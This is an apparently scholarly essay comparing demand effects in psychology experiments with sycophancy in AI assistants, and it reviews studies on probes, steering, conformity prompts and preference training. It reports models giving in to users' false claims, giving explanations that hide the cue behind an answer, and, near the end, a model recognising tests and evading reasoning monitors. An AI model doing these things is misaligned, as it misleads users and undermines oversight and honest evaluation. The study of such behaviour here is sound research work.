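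The first subject is doing what the experimenter seems to like, which meets two of Li and colleagues' conditions. But he asked her to make up sentences, so if she writes "I forgot the keys", she is not claiming to have forgotten any keys. He may draw the wrong conclusion about verbal conditioning from her sentences, but she has not told him anything false.

The woman who told Page that she "marked Bill bad" is harder to classify. Her rating misstated her feelings about her husband's name to suit the experiment. But the experimenter presumably had no opinion of the name Bill, so she was supplying a result rather than matching his beliefs the way an AI assistant might match a user's politics. Li and colleagues' definition covers her more easily because a cue can be a preference. The ordinary definition requires seeking an advantage, and nothing she told Page suggests that she expected to gain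 anything.

A telephone interviewee who shifts her stated opinion toward the view the caller seems to hold is closer to the usual idea of a sycophant. If she privately disagrees and wants the caller to think well of her, every definition in the table applies. If she has changed her mind because she likes the caller, she is sincere, and most people would call her impressionable. Li and colleagues would still count her answer as sycophantic, because "good" is not a reason for or against a festival.

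*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its rules for judging AI assistants. In one example, a team lead believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. An assistant should not defer to his seniority or give way because he insists, but it should change its view if he produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. Under these rules, whether a change of opinion is acceptable depends on the reason for it, not on its sincerity.

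Wanting approval is not enough to make someone a sycophant. Anxious subjects have the motive that the ordinary definition requires, but they often don't flatter anyone. The students in Sigall and colleagues' experiment copied telephone numbers quickly when speed made them look able. They wanted a psychologist's good opinion, but copying numbers quickly is not flattery.

The definitions differ most over the subject who noticed nothing. If approval gradually changed her opinion of a festival without her knowledge, she had no purpose and told no lie, so she would not be a sycophant under the dictionary definitions or Germani and Spitale's. She would still meet Li and colleagues' conditions, because the interviewer gave a cue, her answer moved towards it, and she had no better reason for the change. Anyone who calls a language model sycophantic without assuming it has motives should be willing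 to call her sycophantic too. Greenspoon's unaware students are a different case, because they were only saying plural nouns and had no opinion to compromise.

### The case for and against the comparison

The case for calling the cooperative subject a sycophant rests on why she gives her answer. Suppose two students rate the nonsense syllable YOF as pleasant, but one would have rated it unpleasant if the experimenter had seemed to want that. That student's rating shows the experimenter only what he seemed to want, and a flatterer's opinion is worthless for the same reason.

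The setting also fits sycophancy, since the experimenter is an expert with some authority over the student, who may suspect that he is judging her. Some subjects do seem to want his approval. Corneille and Lush cite a 1972 experiment by Goldstein and colleagues in which volunteers responded more strongly to "good" in a pronoun task than non-volunteers did. The researchers had predicted this because they presumed that volunteers have a greater need for approval. But volunteers may differ in other ways, and Rosenthal and colleagues found no extra conditioning in women who scored high on need for approval.

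Many subjects want to help, and someone who gives up an hour to be useful to science is not fawning on anyone. Since "sycophant" is a term of contempt, this is a good reason not to apply it to her character. It does less to defend her answers, because a false rating does not help science even if she thinks it does. Ajeya Cotra, in an account that Rehani and colleagues quote, described sycophants as people who want to make someone happy in the short term "regardless of long-term consequences". The good subject differs in that she cares about the consequences, although she is mistaken about them.

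The cooperative subject may also believe that she has been asked to go along. Page suggested that some students who had noticed the pairings took the rating scale as a test of whether they had caught on. A student who thought this would mark YOF as "pleasant" to show that she knew which words it went with. She would be honestly answering a different question from the one printed. The phrase "Mark the right answers" in Page's questionnaire fits this reading. He did not count how many students understood the task this way, so nobody can say how much of the effect they account for.

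### Reporting one's own judgement

These objections suggest that perhaps a subject can be sycophantic only when her words purport to report her own judgement and she changes them to please the listener. When her words do not purport to do this, she is only carrying out a task. This distinction explains why sentences made up from cards seem harmless and opinions about a festival do not. It also explains why nobody would call Orne's simulators sycophants, since one experimenter had told them to pretend.

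The rating of "Bill" shows that speaker and listener may disagree about what an answer is supposed to report. The woman thought she was making her mark "for purposes of this experiment". But a scale for rating a name looks like a request for her feelings about it, and an experimenter who did not ask further would have taken her mark as a report of those feelings. The listener's reasonable understanding seems the better guide, because otherwise any flatterer could excuse himself by saying that he was only playing a part. By that standard, her rating was a false report of her judgement, although she did not try to hide this from Page when he asked.

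Speech shaped by approval is not necessarily sycophantic, even when it purports to give the speaker's own view. Verplanck's roommates presented their opinions as their own when they said "I think", but a man who expresses more of his opinions because his friend enjoys them can still mean every one of them.

Pulipaka and colleagues' example of the missed deadline suggests that the line is also too narrow. In one version, the assistant correctly says that nobody has shown the delay to be deliberate, but then drafts a complaint demanding the colleague's dismissal. Pulipaka and colleagues count this as a failure, although the draft is the user's letter and does not report the assistant's opinion. One can extend the line to cover this case, because handing over a draft without comment suggests that sending it would be reasonable. Li and colleagues likewise include replies that omit a needed correction,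 which can mislead without stating anything false.

The line works better when combined with a condition about reasons. An answer is sycophantic if the speaker presents it, openly or by implication, as their own judgement, and its content depends on what the listener wants to hear instead of on reasons for thinking it true. The speaker need not be fearful or ambitious, and may or may not be sincere. This definition covers the shifted opinion and the rating of "Bill", but not the pronouns. It also covers the reports of tasting salt, if people tasted it because the experimenter seemed to expect them to. That may seem harsh on people who reported their experience honestly, which is a reason to call particular answers sycophantic and not the people who gave them.

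By this standard, a subject in a pronoun task may be more sycophantic in the interview afterwards than during the task. Her sentences with "I" make no claims, but when she tells the interviewer that she noticed no connection, she is making a claim about herself, perhaps because a psychologist would prefer a naive subject. Rosenthal and colleagues suspected this of the women who most needed approval. The Cincinnati students who concealed the tip from the corridor are a less clear case, since some may have been protecting the stranger rather than trying to please the experimenter.

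## Assistants that answer according to what they think the user wants

Messages to AI assistants often contain clues to the answer the user wants. A user may mention which answer she favours, sound upset, or end a question with "right?" Researchers can send an assistant the same question hundreds of times and change only the clue, which nobody could do with Greenspoon's students. The answers often change a great deal, but the cause is harder to establish. The assistant might infer what the user hopes to hear and supply it, as Orne's good subject does. Or it might have learned that agreement usually follows certain phrases, without inferring anything about what the user wants.

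### Asking a model what the user wants

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that language models make inferences about the user. They told each model to give its three most likely "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each, before answering the user's message. In one message, someone who regularly parked in spaces reserved for pregnant women and other groups asked whether this was really so bad. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 that the user was annoyed at the reserved spaces, 0.3 that they wanted the behaviour excused, and 0.2 that they resented rules in general.

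The researchers did this with 500 messages from each of several collections. Three of the collections consisted of personal questions, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In these three, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions, appearing in 12 to 16 per cent of them. On the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28 per cent of GPT-4o's descriptions and 27 per cent of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations, the most common phrases were about creative writing. These figures exclude descriptions that express the same idea in other words, but include cases where validation was only the model's third guess. The other models were from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. All the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, so they are well behind the best models of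 late 2026.

In a second version, the models scored nine assumptions about the user from 0 to 1, such as "the user is seeking validation" and "the user is right". The researchers could isolate the cue to what the user wants by using trivia questions, whereas it is normally spread through the whole message. When users only asked a question, the average score for seeking validation was 0.16. It rose to 0.57 when the user added the correct answer as a guess ("I think it's...") and to 0.49 when the guess was wrong. The topic stayed the same, so the increase came from the hint of a preference.

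*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports a similar test with political questions. Earlier audits had found that language models answer more like Democrats than Republicans, and the six models tested here did too. When asked which answer the questioner would want to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the user as conservative, their leftward lean collapsed and in several cases reversed. When it described the user as progressive, their answers barely changed. This difference would be expected if the models already treated an unidentified questioner as progressive. The 75 per cent figure is weaker evidence than the response to a conservative user, because a model that favours Democratic answers for some other reason might also choose them when asked what someone else wants to hear.

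A model's description of a user, given on request, may also have little to do with how it normally replies. Cheng and colleagues found that asking for the scores could make the reply that followed more sycophantic, so their questions partly changed the behaviour they wanted to explain. Staats had criticised Page's questionnaire for much the same reason. *Social Priors* (2026) used Cheng and colleagues' method to compare an ordinary model with "prosocial" and "antisocial" versions produced by further training. The antisocial version was more likely to describe users as seeking validation, but it was no more sycophantic than the others.

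### Changing the assumption inside the model

To test whether the assumptions affect replies, Cheng and colleagues looked for them in the models' internal activity. As a language model processes a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers used linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, to predict how highly a model would score an assumption about the user. They trained 63 probes on two Llama models from 2024, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They used about 10,000 messages for training and 2,500 for testing. Given one message with a high score and one with a low score, the probes for the larger model ranked them correctly more than 80% of the time.

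The weights of a probe also define a direction in which the activations can move. Researchers can push a model in that direction while it writes, which they call steering:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the model's normal activations, v is the probe's direction, and α is the strength of the push along v, which Cheng and colleagues varied from −4 to 4. With the probe for "the user is seeking emotional support", a positive α makes the activations look more like those for a message from someone who wants comfort, and a negative α makes them look less like those.

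A language model then rated the steered replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of "social sycophancy": emotional validation, indirectness (vague suggestions instead of clear statements) and acceptance of the user's framing of the problem. The emotional-support assumption had the most consistent effects. All seven of its probes made replies more validating as α increased, with a rank correlation of 1.00, and made them more indirect too. Six of the seven probes for "seeking validation" also made replies significantly more validating, but their effect on indirectness was inconsistent, and two of them significantly reduced it.

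A rank correlation of 1.00 means that the replies became more validating with each increase in α, but it does not measure the size of the change. Cheng and colleagues describe the overall change in acceptance of the user's framing as small. Steering also had only weak and noisy effects on whether models gave in to wrong answers to trivia questions or corrected false beliefs about cancer. The assumptions therefore seem to affect how warmly and directly a model replies much more than how accurate its replies are.

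At the strengths tested, this steering lowered an automatic measure of the replies' quality by at most about 10 per cent. Steering with probes trained to detect sycophancy itself lowered it by more than 50 per cent in the worst case. The researchers concluded that assumptions about the user are an intermediate step towards sycophancy. The result is compatible with that, but one method can have milder side effects than another for many reasons.

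Cheng and colleagues expected a model to become less sycophantic when they steered it towards the assumption that "the user is seeking objectivity". Instead, replies became significantly more indirect with six of the seven probes. The same steering was associated with giving in more often to users' wrong answers on trivia questions, and it made models worse at correcting false beliefs about cancer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and so more direct. If so, a model that correctly assumes a user wants an objective view may still set out several sides without committing to any of them.

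These experiments provide better evidence than the descriptions alone that the model infers what the user wants, because changing its internal activity changed its replies. But the probes may have detected something simpler than the user's wishes. People who want comfort usually write about distressing things, so a probe for "seeking emotional support" may partly detect distress. Pushing the model's activity in that probe's direction would make its replies more comforting even if the model represented nothing about what the user hoped to hear.

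### What people expect from an AI

Cheng and colleagues think models make these assumptions about what users want because they learned from conversations between people. When a friend asks "I didn't mess that up, did I?", she usually wants reassurance. The researchers wanted to know whether people also expect reassurance when they ask an AI such a question.

The researchers had GPT-4o write 48 pairs of questions, which they then checked by hand. In each pair, one question hinted at a wish for reassurance and the other asked for an assessment of the same situation. They also used 50 of the Reddit posts. One group of paid online participants said what kind of support the asker mainly wanted. Another group imagined putting the question to an AI and said what kind of support they would expect. The table shows how many chose reassurance or emotional support over objective information.

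| Questions | What the person asking is seeking | What people would expect from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phrased to seek reassurance | 94% | 58% |
| Reddit posts | 68% | 54% |

People expect more objectivity from an AI, but more than half still expected reassurance or comfort from it, so a model that assumed this about these questions would be right more often than not. The two groups also answered different questions. Someone may expect facts from a machine because she doubts it can comfort her, even though she wants comfort. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that expectations may differ from preferences.

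A further test largely avoids this mismatch. The researchers showed people 90 messages, described either simply as messages or as messages to an AI, and asked them what the writer wanted. People who thought the messages were for an AI saw significantly more desire for information and practical help. If models learned how to read such messages from human conversation, they will sometimes offer comfort to people who wanted an answer.

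### Naming Asch's experiment

In Cheng and colleagues' research, the cue was in the user's message. A researcher can also tell a model directly which experiment it is in, much as the stranger in the Cincinnati corridor told students what the experimenter wanted. Bose (2026) did this with Solomon Asch's conformity study in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line, after several others in the room, who were working for him, had all given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but people went along with the group about a third of the time.

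Bose gave language models a written version of the Asch conformity experiment in which five scripted participants answered first. Half of the prompts described it as a routine group task, and the others said that the model was taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an openly downloadable model from 2025, never conformed when the prompt did not name the experiment, but conformed on 83.3 per cent of the trials that tested conformity when it did. Two Llama models from 2024, which Cheng and colleagues had also steered, conformed on less than 1 per cent of those trials with either prompt.

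The name did not make gpt-oss-120B misjudge the lines. In replies that followed the group, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. It also conformed more than twice as often as Asch's subjects. A model imitating those subjects accurately would have resisted the group most of the time, but this one usually conformed, which is the behaviour the experiment is famous for. When strings of invented symbols replaced the lines, it conformed on 39.2 per cent of trials.

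This looks very much like a subject who learns the hypothesis and confirms it. But the model may have read "conformity experiment" as an instruction to conform, without inferring what the researcher hoped to find. Bose raises this possibility and suggests a control that he had not yet run, in which the prompt calls the line task a study of something else. If gpt-oss-120B then stopped conforming, it would be following the label.

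Another of Bose's experiments with gpt-oss-120B tested framing, the finding that people prefer a guaranteed outcome when a choice is described in terms of lives saved, but are more willing to gamble when the same choice is described in terms of deaths. Without the word "framing", the model almost always chose the guaranteed outcome. With it, the model chose that outcome 99.4 per cent of the time when the prompt described gains and 37.5 per cent of the time when it described losses. The word is not an instruction to choose differently in the two cases, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned about such experiments.

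By contrast, naming a study of sunk costs had no effect. People often continue with a failing project because they have already spent money on it, but the model did not do so under any condition. It therefore does not always produce the textbook result when it has enough information to do so. The experiments show that one of the three models can use knowledge of a famous study to produce the expected result, but not that it wants to help the researcher or would recognise the study without the name.

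### A friend's question and an expert's

Telling a model that it is a friend or an expert can affect its answers as much as mentioning an experiment. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, with pairs of opposite opinions. The user might say in one conversation that cats are better than dogs, and in another that dogs are better than cats. If the model agrees both times, its answers cannot reflect a stable preference. The model often agreed that books are better than films, for example, but tended to reject the reverse, so Buchan did not count this as sycophancy.

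Seven of the 25 topics produced frequent agreement with both sides. Buchan then presented the opinions in three ways:

| Framing | What the prompt said | Agreement on the seven topics |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | The model is a friend and should give its "genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis"; the user's view begins "I think" | 93% |
| Neutral | The prompt states the opinion and asks whether the model agrees | 5% |
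| Expert | The model is an expert giving an honest assessment of what "a user claims" | 2% |

Buchan had chosen these topics because the model agreed with both sides under the casual framing. That choice guaranteed a high figure for the casual framing, but it cannot explain a drop to 5 per cent. However, the casual prompt differs from the neutral one in several ways. It makes the model a friend, presents the opinion as the user's own, and discourages balance, which is close to an instruction to take a side. Any of these differences could have raised agreement. The results show that the model is very sensitive to wording. They are consistent with the model inferring that the user wants agreement, but they could also have occurred without that inference.

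Under the other two framings, the model mostly refused to endorse cats or dogs, so those answers did not reveal what it "really" thought either. Even under the casual framing, it agreed with clearly false statements, such as "the Earth is flat", less than 6 per cent of the time. Buchan repeated part of the study with another small model, Mistral 7B, and found a similar division between topics where it agreed with both sides and topics where it did not.

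A researcher who had used only the neutral prompt would have found almost no sycophancy in this model. Users seldom write as neutrally as researchers do, so a test with one neutral prompt may underestimate how sycophantic a model will be in use. *SyPS* (2026) warns of the same problem after testing how models respond to cues such as confidence, distress and a desire for validation.

### "Right?" and "maybe?"

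A much smaller change in wording can be enough. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions with no correct answer, such as what to call a cat or whether to rent or buy a home. The models spanned about four years of releases, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to autumn 2026 models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They had to answer yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in each decision so that a model's preference for one would cancel out.

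The cue was a single word at the end of the sentence. "Luna is the better choice, right?" suggests that the user wants confirmation, while "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" sounds less sure. Parikh compared both with a neutral question worded in three ways. The table shows how often the average model said yes.

| Neutral question | Neutral | "Right?" | "Maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
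| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Nearly every model agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Part of this difference may come from the literal meaning of "maybe", because a model can consistently say that Luna might be the better name and that Willow might be too. The difference was smaller but still present for "Should I go with Luna?", where that reading is less natural.

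Newer models also tended to resist the tag "right?" more. Compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", the tag raised agreement by 7 percentage points in Claude 3 Haiku (2024) but lowered it by 39 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, it raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. But when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", older models also resisted the tag, and the order of release no longer predicted the result.

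Parikh tested whether newer models recognise when someone is seeking agreement and refuse to give it, using a sentence that reveals the same preference without a tag: "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" Agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. In GPT-5.6 Luna (the shared name is a coincidence), the tag lowered agreement by 28 points and the plain statement raised it by 48. A model that inferred which answer the user wanted, then either supplied or resisted it, should have moved in the same direction both times.

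The two sentences may express different wishes. "Right?" asks for confirmation, whereas someone who has settled on a name may only want a kind word about her decision. Parikh therefore also tried "I'm leaning toward Luna", which leaves the decision open. Of the 17 models in this test that had resisted the tag, 15 agreed at least as often as they did with the neutral question. This makes a difference in wishes a less convincing explanation, though Parikh accepts that his method cannot distinguish a learned reaction to the tag from a judgement that happens to follow it. A "no" could also be a refusal to choose for the user, so less agreement does not always mean more disagreement. Still, this is the strongest evidence here that models can respond to the form of a request without working out the wish behind it.

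### When the user will not see the answer

By Kelman's test, someone who is merely complying should stop when the other person can no longer observe her. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a similar test on four models from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and added a user's claim that a wrong option was right. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it.

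The user's claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. The researchers checked separately that the models understood who would see their answers and could use that information. They also told the models in both cases that only factual correctness would affect their score, which may have removed any reason to please the user before the comparison began. But the models still agreed with some false claims under those instructions, which a wish for the user's approval explains poorly.

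Shapira and colleagues think the models were treating the claim as evidence. The same false claim was more persuasive when it seemed to come from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. In another test, where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent. For suggestions from a reliable source, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent, so Opus, which looked less sycophantic, was also much less willing to accept good information.

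Shapira and colleagues found that an unsupported claim influenced models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and *BASIL* (2025) reports the same for stated beliefs. Because the information is equally good in both cases, the user's extra influence is the effect that most resembles a response to the user's wishes.

A model may not give the answer a user wants, even when the user has made that answer plain. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user push a particular answer three times in a row. They tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with extended reasoning switched off. By the end, the models had adopted the user's answer in 1.3 per cent of conversations about established facts, but in 77.0 per cent of those about personal choices.

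On difficult logic puzzles, the models gave in 35.5 per cent of the time when they could not solve the puzzle and 3.5 per cent of the time when they could. Two of the models were retested with maximum reasoning, and neither gave in on any of the difficult puzzles. In de Quidt and colleagues' formula for experimenter demand, the belief about what was wanted would have been close to certain throughout, so differences in that belief cannot explain the different results.

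Yang and colleagues found that adding emotional appeals or bad arguments to the user's demand made almost no difference compared with simply repeating it. Their user always stated the answer he wanted in the same words and changed only what came before it. This is consistent with Parikh's finding that one word can matter a great deal, because Parikh changed the form of the question itself.

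## Where the comparison between subject and assistant holds

Greenspoon ran an experiment to find out whether a murmur of approval would change what his students said. We already know that approval changes what AI assistants say, because their developers deliberately use it for this purpose during training, before any user has sent a message.

### Ratings as reinforcement

Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which produces a base model. It then learns to imitate examples of good replies to requests, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the third stage, preference training, people or other models compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developers then adjust the model to make replies like the chosen ones more likely. Many first use these choices to train a separate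 reward model that scores replies.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal result as an equation:

P_new(reply) = P_old(reply) × e^(β × r) / Z

Here r is the reply's score, β is how hard the developers push towards high scores, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model goes along with a user's mistake 20 per cent of the time and corrects it 80 per cent of the time, and that agreement scores one point more than correction. Agreement rises to about 40 per cent with β at 1, and to about 65 per cent with β at 2. If correction scores one point more instead, agreement falls to about 8 per cent with β at 1. A model that never agreed with the mistake would not start to, because the equation multiplies each reply's existing probability, which for agreement would be zero.

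A high score makes the replies that earn it more frequent, so it is a reinforcer by design. But the experimenter in Cincinnati gave his approval during the session, whereas an assistant has normally received its ratings before the conversation begins, and nobody in the conversation needs to approve of anything. Insko's students kept their new opinions for a week without hearing another "good", which was evidence that they were not merely complying, but the same persistence in an assistant would not be evidence of this.

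Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, compare preference training to an adult supervising a child. They suggest that models show "situational compliance", meaning that they follow rules because they are supervised, without adopting the rules as their own. The comparison fits training better than it fits behavior in conversation. When researchers told GPT-5.6 and Claude models that only an independent grader would see their answers, a user's false claim changed those answers about as much as before.

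In the old dispute, reinforcement and guessing were rival explanations. With an assistant, reinforcement certainly took place, and it may have produced a fixed habit of agreeing. But if raters prefer pleasing answers, they also reward any improvement in working out what will please, so training may have produced a skill of inferring the wanted answer and giving it.

### What raters' choices teach

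In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues gave the best-known account of how preference training produces sycophancy. They found sycophancy in five leading assistants of the time across four kinds of task, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Sharma's team then analysed human preference data from the AI company Anthropic and found that whether a reply matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. People also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

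Raters do not consistently reward agreement, however. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. They also point out that a rater may choose an agreeing reply because it is supportive, or because the rater shares the user's misconception and is trying to reward the truth.

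More recent work has questioned whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

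The estimate that 92 per cent of the sycophancy was already there before preference training slightly understates the importance of that training. One of the tests offers a choice of two opinions, so a model that ignored the user's view would score about 50 per cent. Tülu 3 scored 84.8 per cent on this test before preference training and 92.0 per cent after it. If we count only the part above 50, it had 83 per cent of its later sycophancy beforehand. Yang, Zehr and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Those models had been through preference training themselves, so raters' tastes may have reached the small models through the examples.

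Preference training clearly mattered in one case, though nobody had rewarded agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged the open model OLMo 3 after it had answered factual questions correctly. It switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before preference training and 32 per cent afterwards. For nearly half of the training pairs, the developers had simply treated a large model's reply as better than a small model's. The large model gave way to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one, but this difference was barely visible in the training replies. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9 per cent of all the preferred replies and 6.4 per cent of the rejected ones.

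Training on the large-versus-small pairs alone produced a rate of 35 per cent. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports very little sign of sycophancy in OLMo 3's preference data. The nearest human case is Dulany's student who listed jewels and so produced plural nouns without aiming at them. In both cases, the behaviour the researcher counted rose along with something else.

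Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 saved stages of training. They gave each model a short moral story and a prewritten verdict presented as the model's own, then had a user disagree. In one story, someone bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. Most models yielded to the user to some extent before supervised fine-tuning began. In one version of OLMo 3, an opposing opinion added 24 percentage points to the chance of a changed verdict at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The effect rose to 59 points soon after the developers added instruction examples to the training text.

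### Habit or inference

The two accounts make different predictions when a researcher separates what a user says from what the user hopes to hear.

| Change to the message | Habit of agreeing with any suggested answer | Skill of inferring the wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the user's opinion but leave other clues to the user's hopes | No shift | Shift towards the hoped-for answer |
| Keep the opinion but reverse the hope ("I think it's B, but I'd love to be wrong") | Shift towards B | Shift away from B |
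| Mention B in a way that reveals nothing about the user's hopes | Shift towards B, if the habit is crude enough | No shift |

The best evidence for inference under the first change comes from Cheng and colleagues, who altered a model's internal assumptions about the user and found that this changed how comforting its replies were. Researchers also need a neutral message for comparison, because some apparent compliance is just instability in the model's answers. In Huang and Cai's study, an OLMo 3 model at the end of the first stage of pretraining dropped its verdict 46 per cent of the time after the user merely said they had looked at the question again that evening.

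Yao and colleagues came closest to testing the third change. They put a one-sentence suggestion before multiple-choice questions and measured how much it changed the probabilities that 13 versions of small open models gave to each answer. Measuring probabilities matters because a confident model can keep the same answer even when the suggestion changes its probabilities. Training after the base stage made the models much more confident, so they changed their answers less often, although they gave the suggestions no less weight.

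The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't express anyone's opinion, but it moved every model towards B. The shift was between half as large and just as large as when the models were told that a professor in the field had chosen B. None of the sentences that named an option moved a model away from it, even when the source was described as a stranger who was almost always wrong. A good reasoner would treat that stranger's choice as a reason to avoid B, and a model that answered only to please the user would have no reason to take the stranger into account. The models seem to have a crude habit of moving towards whichever option is named.

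Other sentences are harder to explain that way. "I insist the answer is B" had the strongest effect, but a professor or a stranger who "insisted" had less effect than one who "said" it. If the word worked as a trigger, it should have had the same effect whoever used it. A user who insists shows how much she wants agreement, so this result favours inference. But Yao and colleagues found much the same ranking of sentences in base models, before any preference training. The models may have learned from human writing that people tend to give in to someone who insists.

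The same suggestion had a much larger effect after a model had answered. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, the models with further training switched to B on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they could answer correctly. When it came as a reply to their answer, they switched on 61 to 100 per cent. Most of them gave up high-confidence answers nearly as readily as low-confidence ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance. It could equally be a habit of backing down after an objection, since a model can detect an objection without inferring what the user hopes for.

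Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested eight models on moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale. Arguments for a position close to a model's own moved it more readily than arguments for a distant one, which would not happen if the models simply agreed with anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted a position four or more points away from its own in 157 trials.

The researchers also presented a position as an earlier answer from the model, the user or another AI. GPT-4o adopted it 91 per cent of the time when it was attributed to the model, 44 per cent when it was attributed to the user and 17 per cent when it was attributed to another AI. GPT-4o therefore gave the user's view more weight than another AI's, but if pleasing the user were the main influence, it should not have adopted its own supposed answer twice as often as the user's. In the newer GPT-5.4, the gap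 between the model's own supposed answer and another AI's was only five percentage points.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, examined the internal workings of models responding to claims such as "18 − 12 = 5". They could steer a model to agree with more false claims while hardly changing how often it agreed with true ones. This is evidence against explaining sycophancy as a single overactive habit of agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues take it as support for the view that training produces sycophancy as a policy, but the model may only represent which claims are false, without necessarily representing anything about the user's wishes.

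Skill at guessing also cannot explain why models trained from the same base give in to the user on different questions. In Huang and Cai's experiment, the user stated his opinion, so every model had the same information about what he wanted. Yet the version of a model saved just after preference training predicted which questions the finished model would give in on far better than another model from the same base did. In Dulany's terms, the models differed more in their motivation to comply, if a model can have one, than in knowing what they were supposed to say.

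Several learned tendencies fit these results better than either simple account, neither of which fits them all. The tendencies are to favour any answer the message mentions, to give some speakers more weight than others, and to back down readily. Some models also seem to use assumptions about what the user wants.

Assistants' ability to infer what a user wants may be quite limited. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, collected 12,000 real conversations and used people's follow-up messages to identify what they had wanted from the first reply. They found an average of about three expectations per conversation. The models they tested, GPT-4o and several small ones, missed many of these even with ten guesses. However, the collection favours expectations that an assistant had already failed to meet, and agreeing with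 an opinion the user has just stated requires much less insight.

### A model's account of its own assumptions

A researcher can question one copy of a model and observe the replies of another copy that never saw the questions. This avoids the problem Staats saw in Page's questionnaire, whose questions might have suggested the answers. Cheng and colleagues could also test an assumption by changing it, which nobody could do with Greenspoon's students.

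These are advantages of the experiments and do not make the report itself more trustworthy. Verplanck said that a subject's account is also behaviour with its own causes. This applies even more plainly to a model, because training may have shaped its descriptions of users along with everything else it writes.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models' explanations of their answers can be misleading. When they added cues to questions, such as a suggested answer, the models' answers shifted toward the cues. Cues pointing to wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' step-by-step explanations justified the new answers without mentioning the cue. Some of the Cincinnati students also kept quiet about the tip they had heard, perhaps to protect a stranger. A model may leave out the cue without hiding anything, because whatever determined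 the answer may have played no part in producing the explanation.

A model's stated assumptions are therefore better evidence than a subject's interview only if a researcher has checked them against the model's internal activity or the behaviour of a copy that nobody questioned.

### Recognising a test

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a November 2026 report on the model's safety tests, the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

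Recognising a test may lead a model away from pleasing the user. In a typical test for sycophancy, the scripted user wants agreement, while the researchers hope the model will correct him. If the model recognised the test and did what the researchers hoped, it would seem less sycophantic than it is in ordinary use. Orne would recognise this as an effect of demand characteristics, in which the model pleases the researchers rather than the user.

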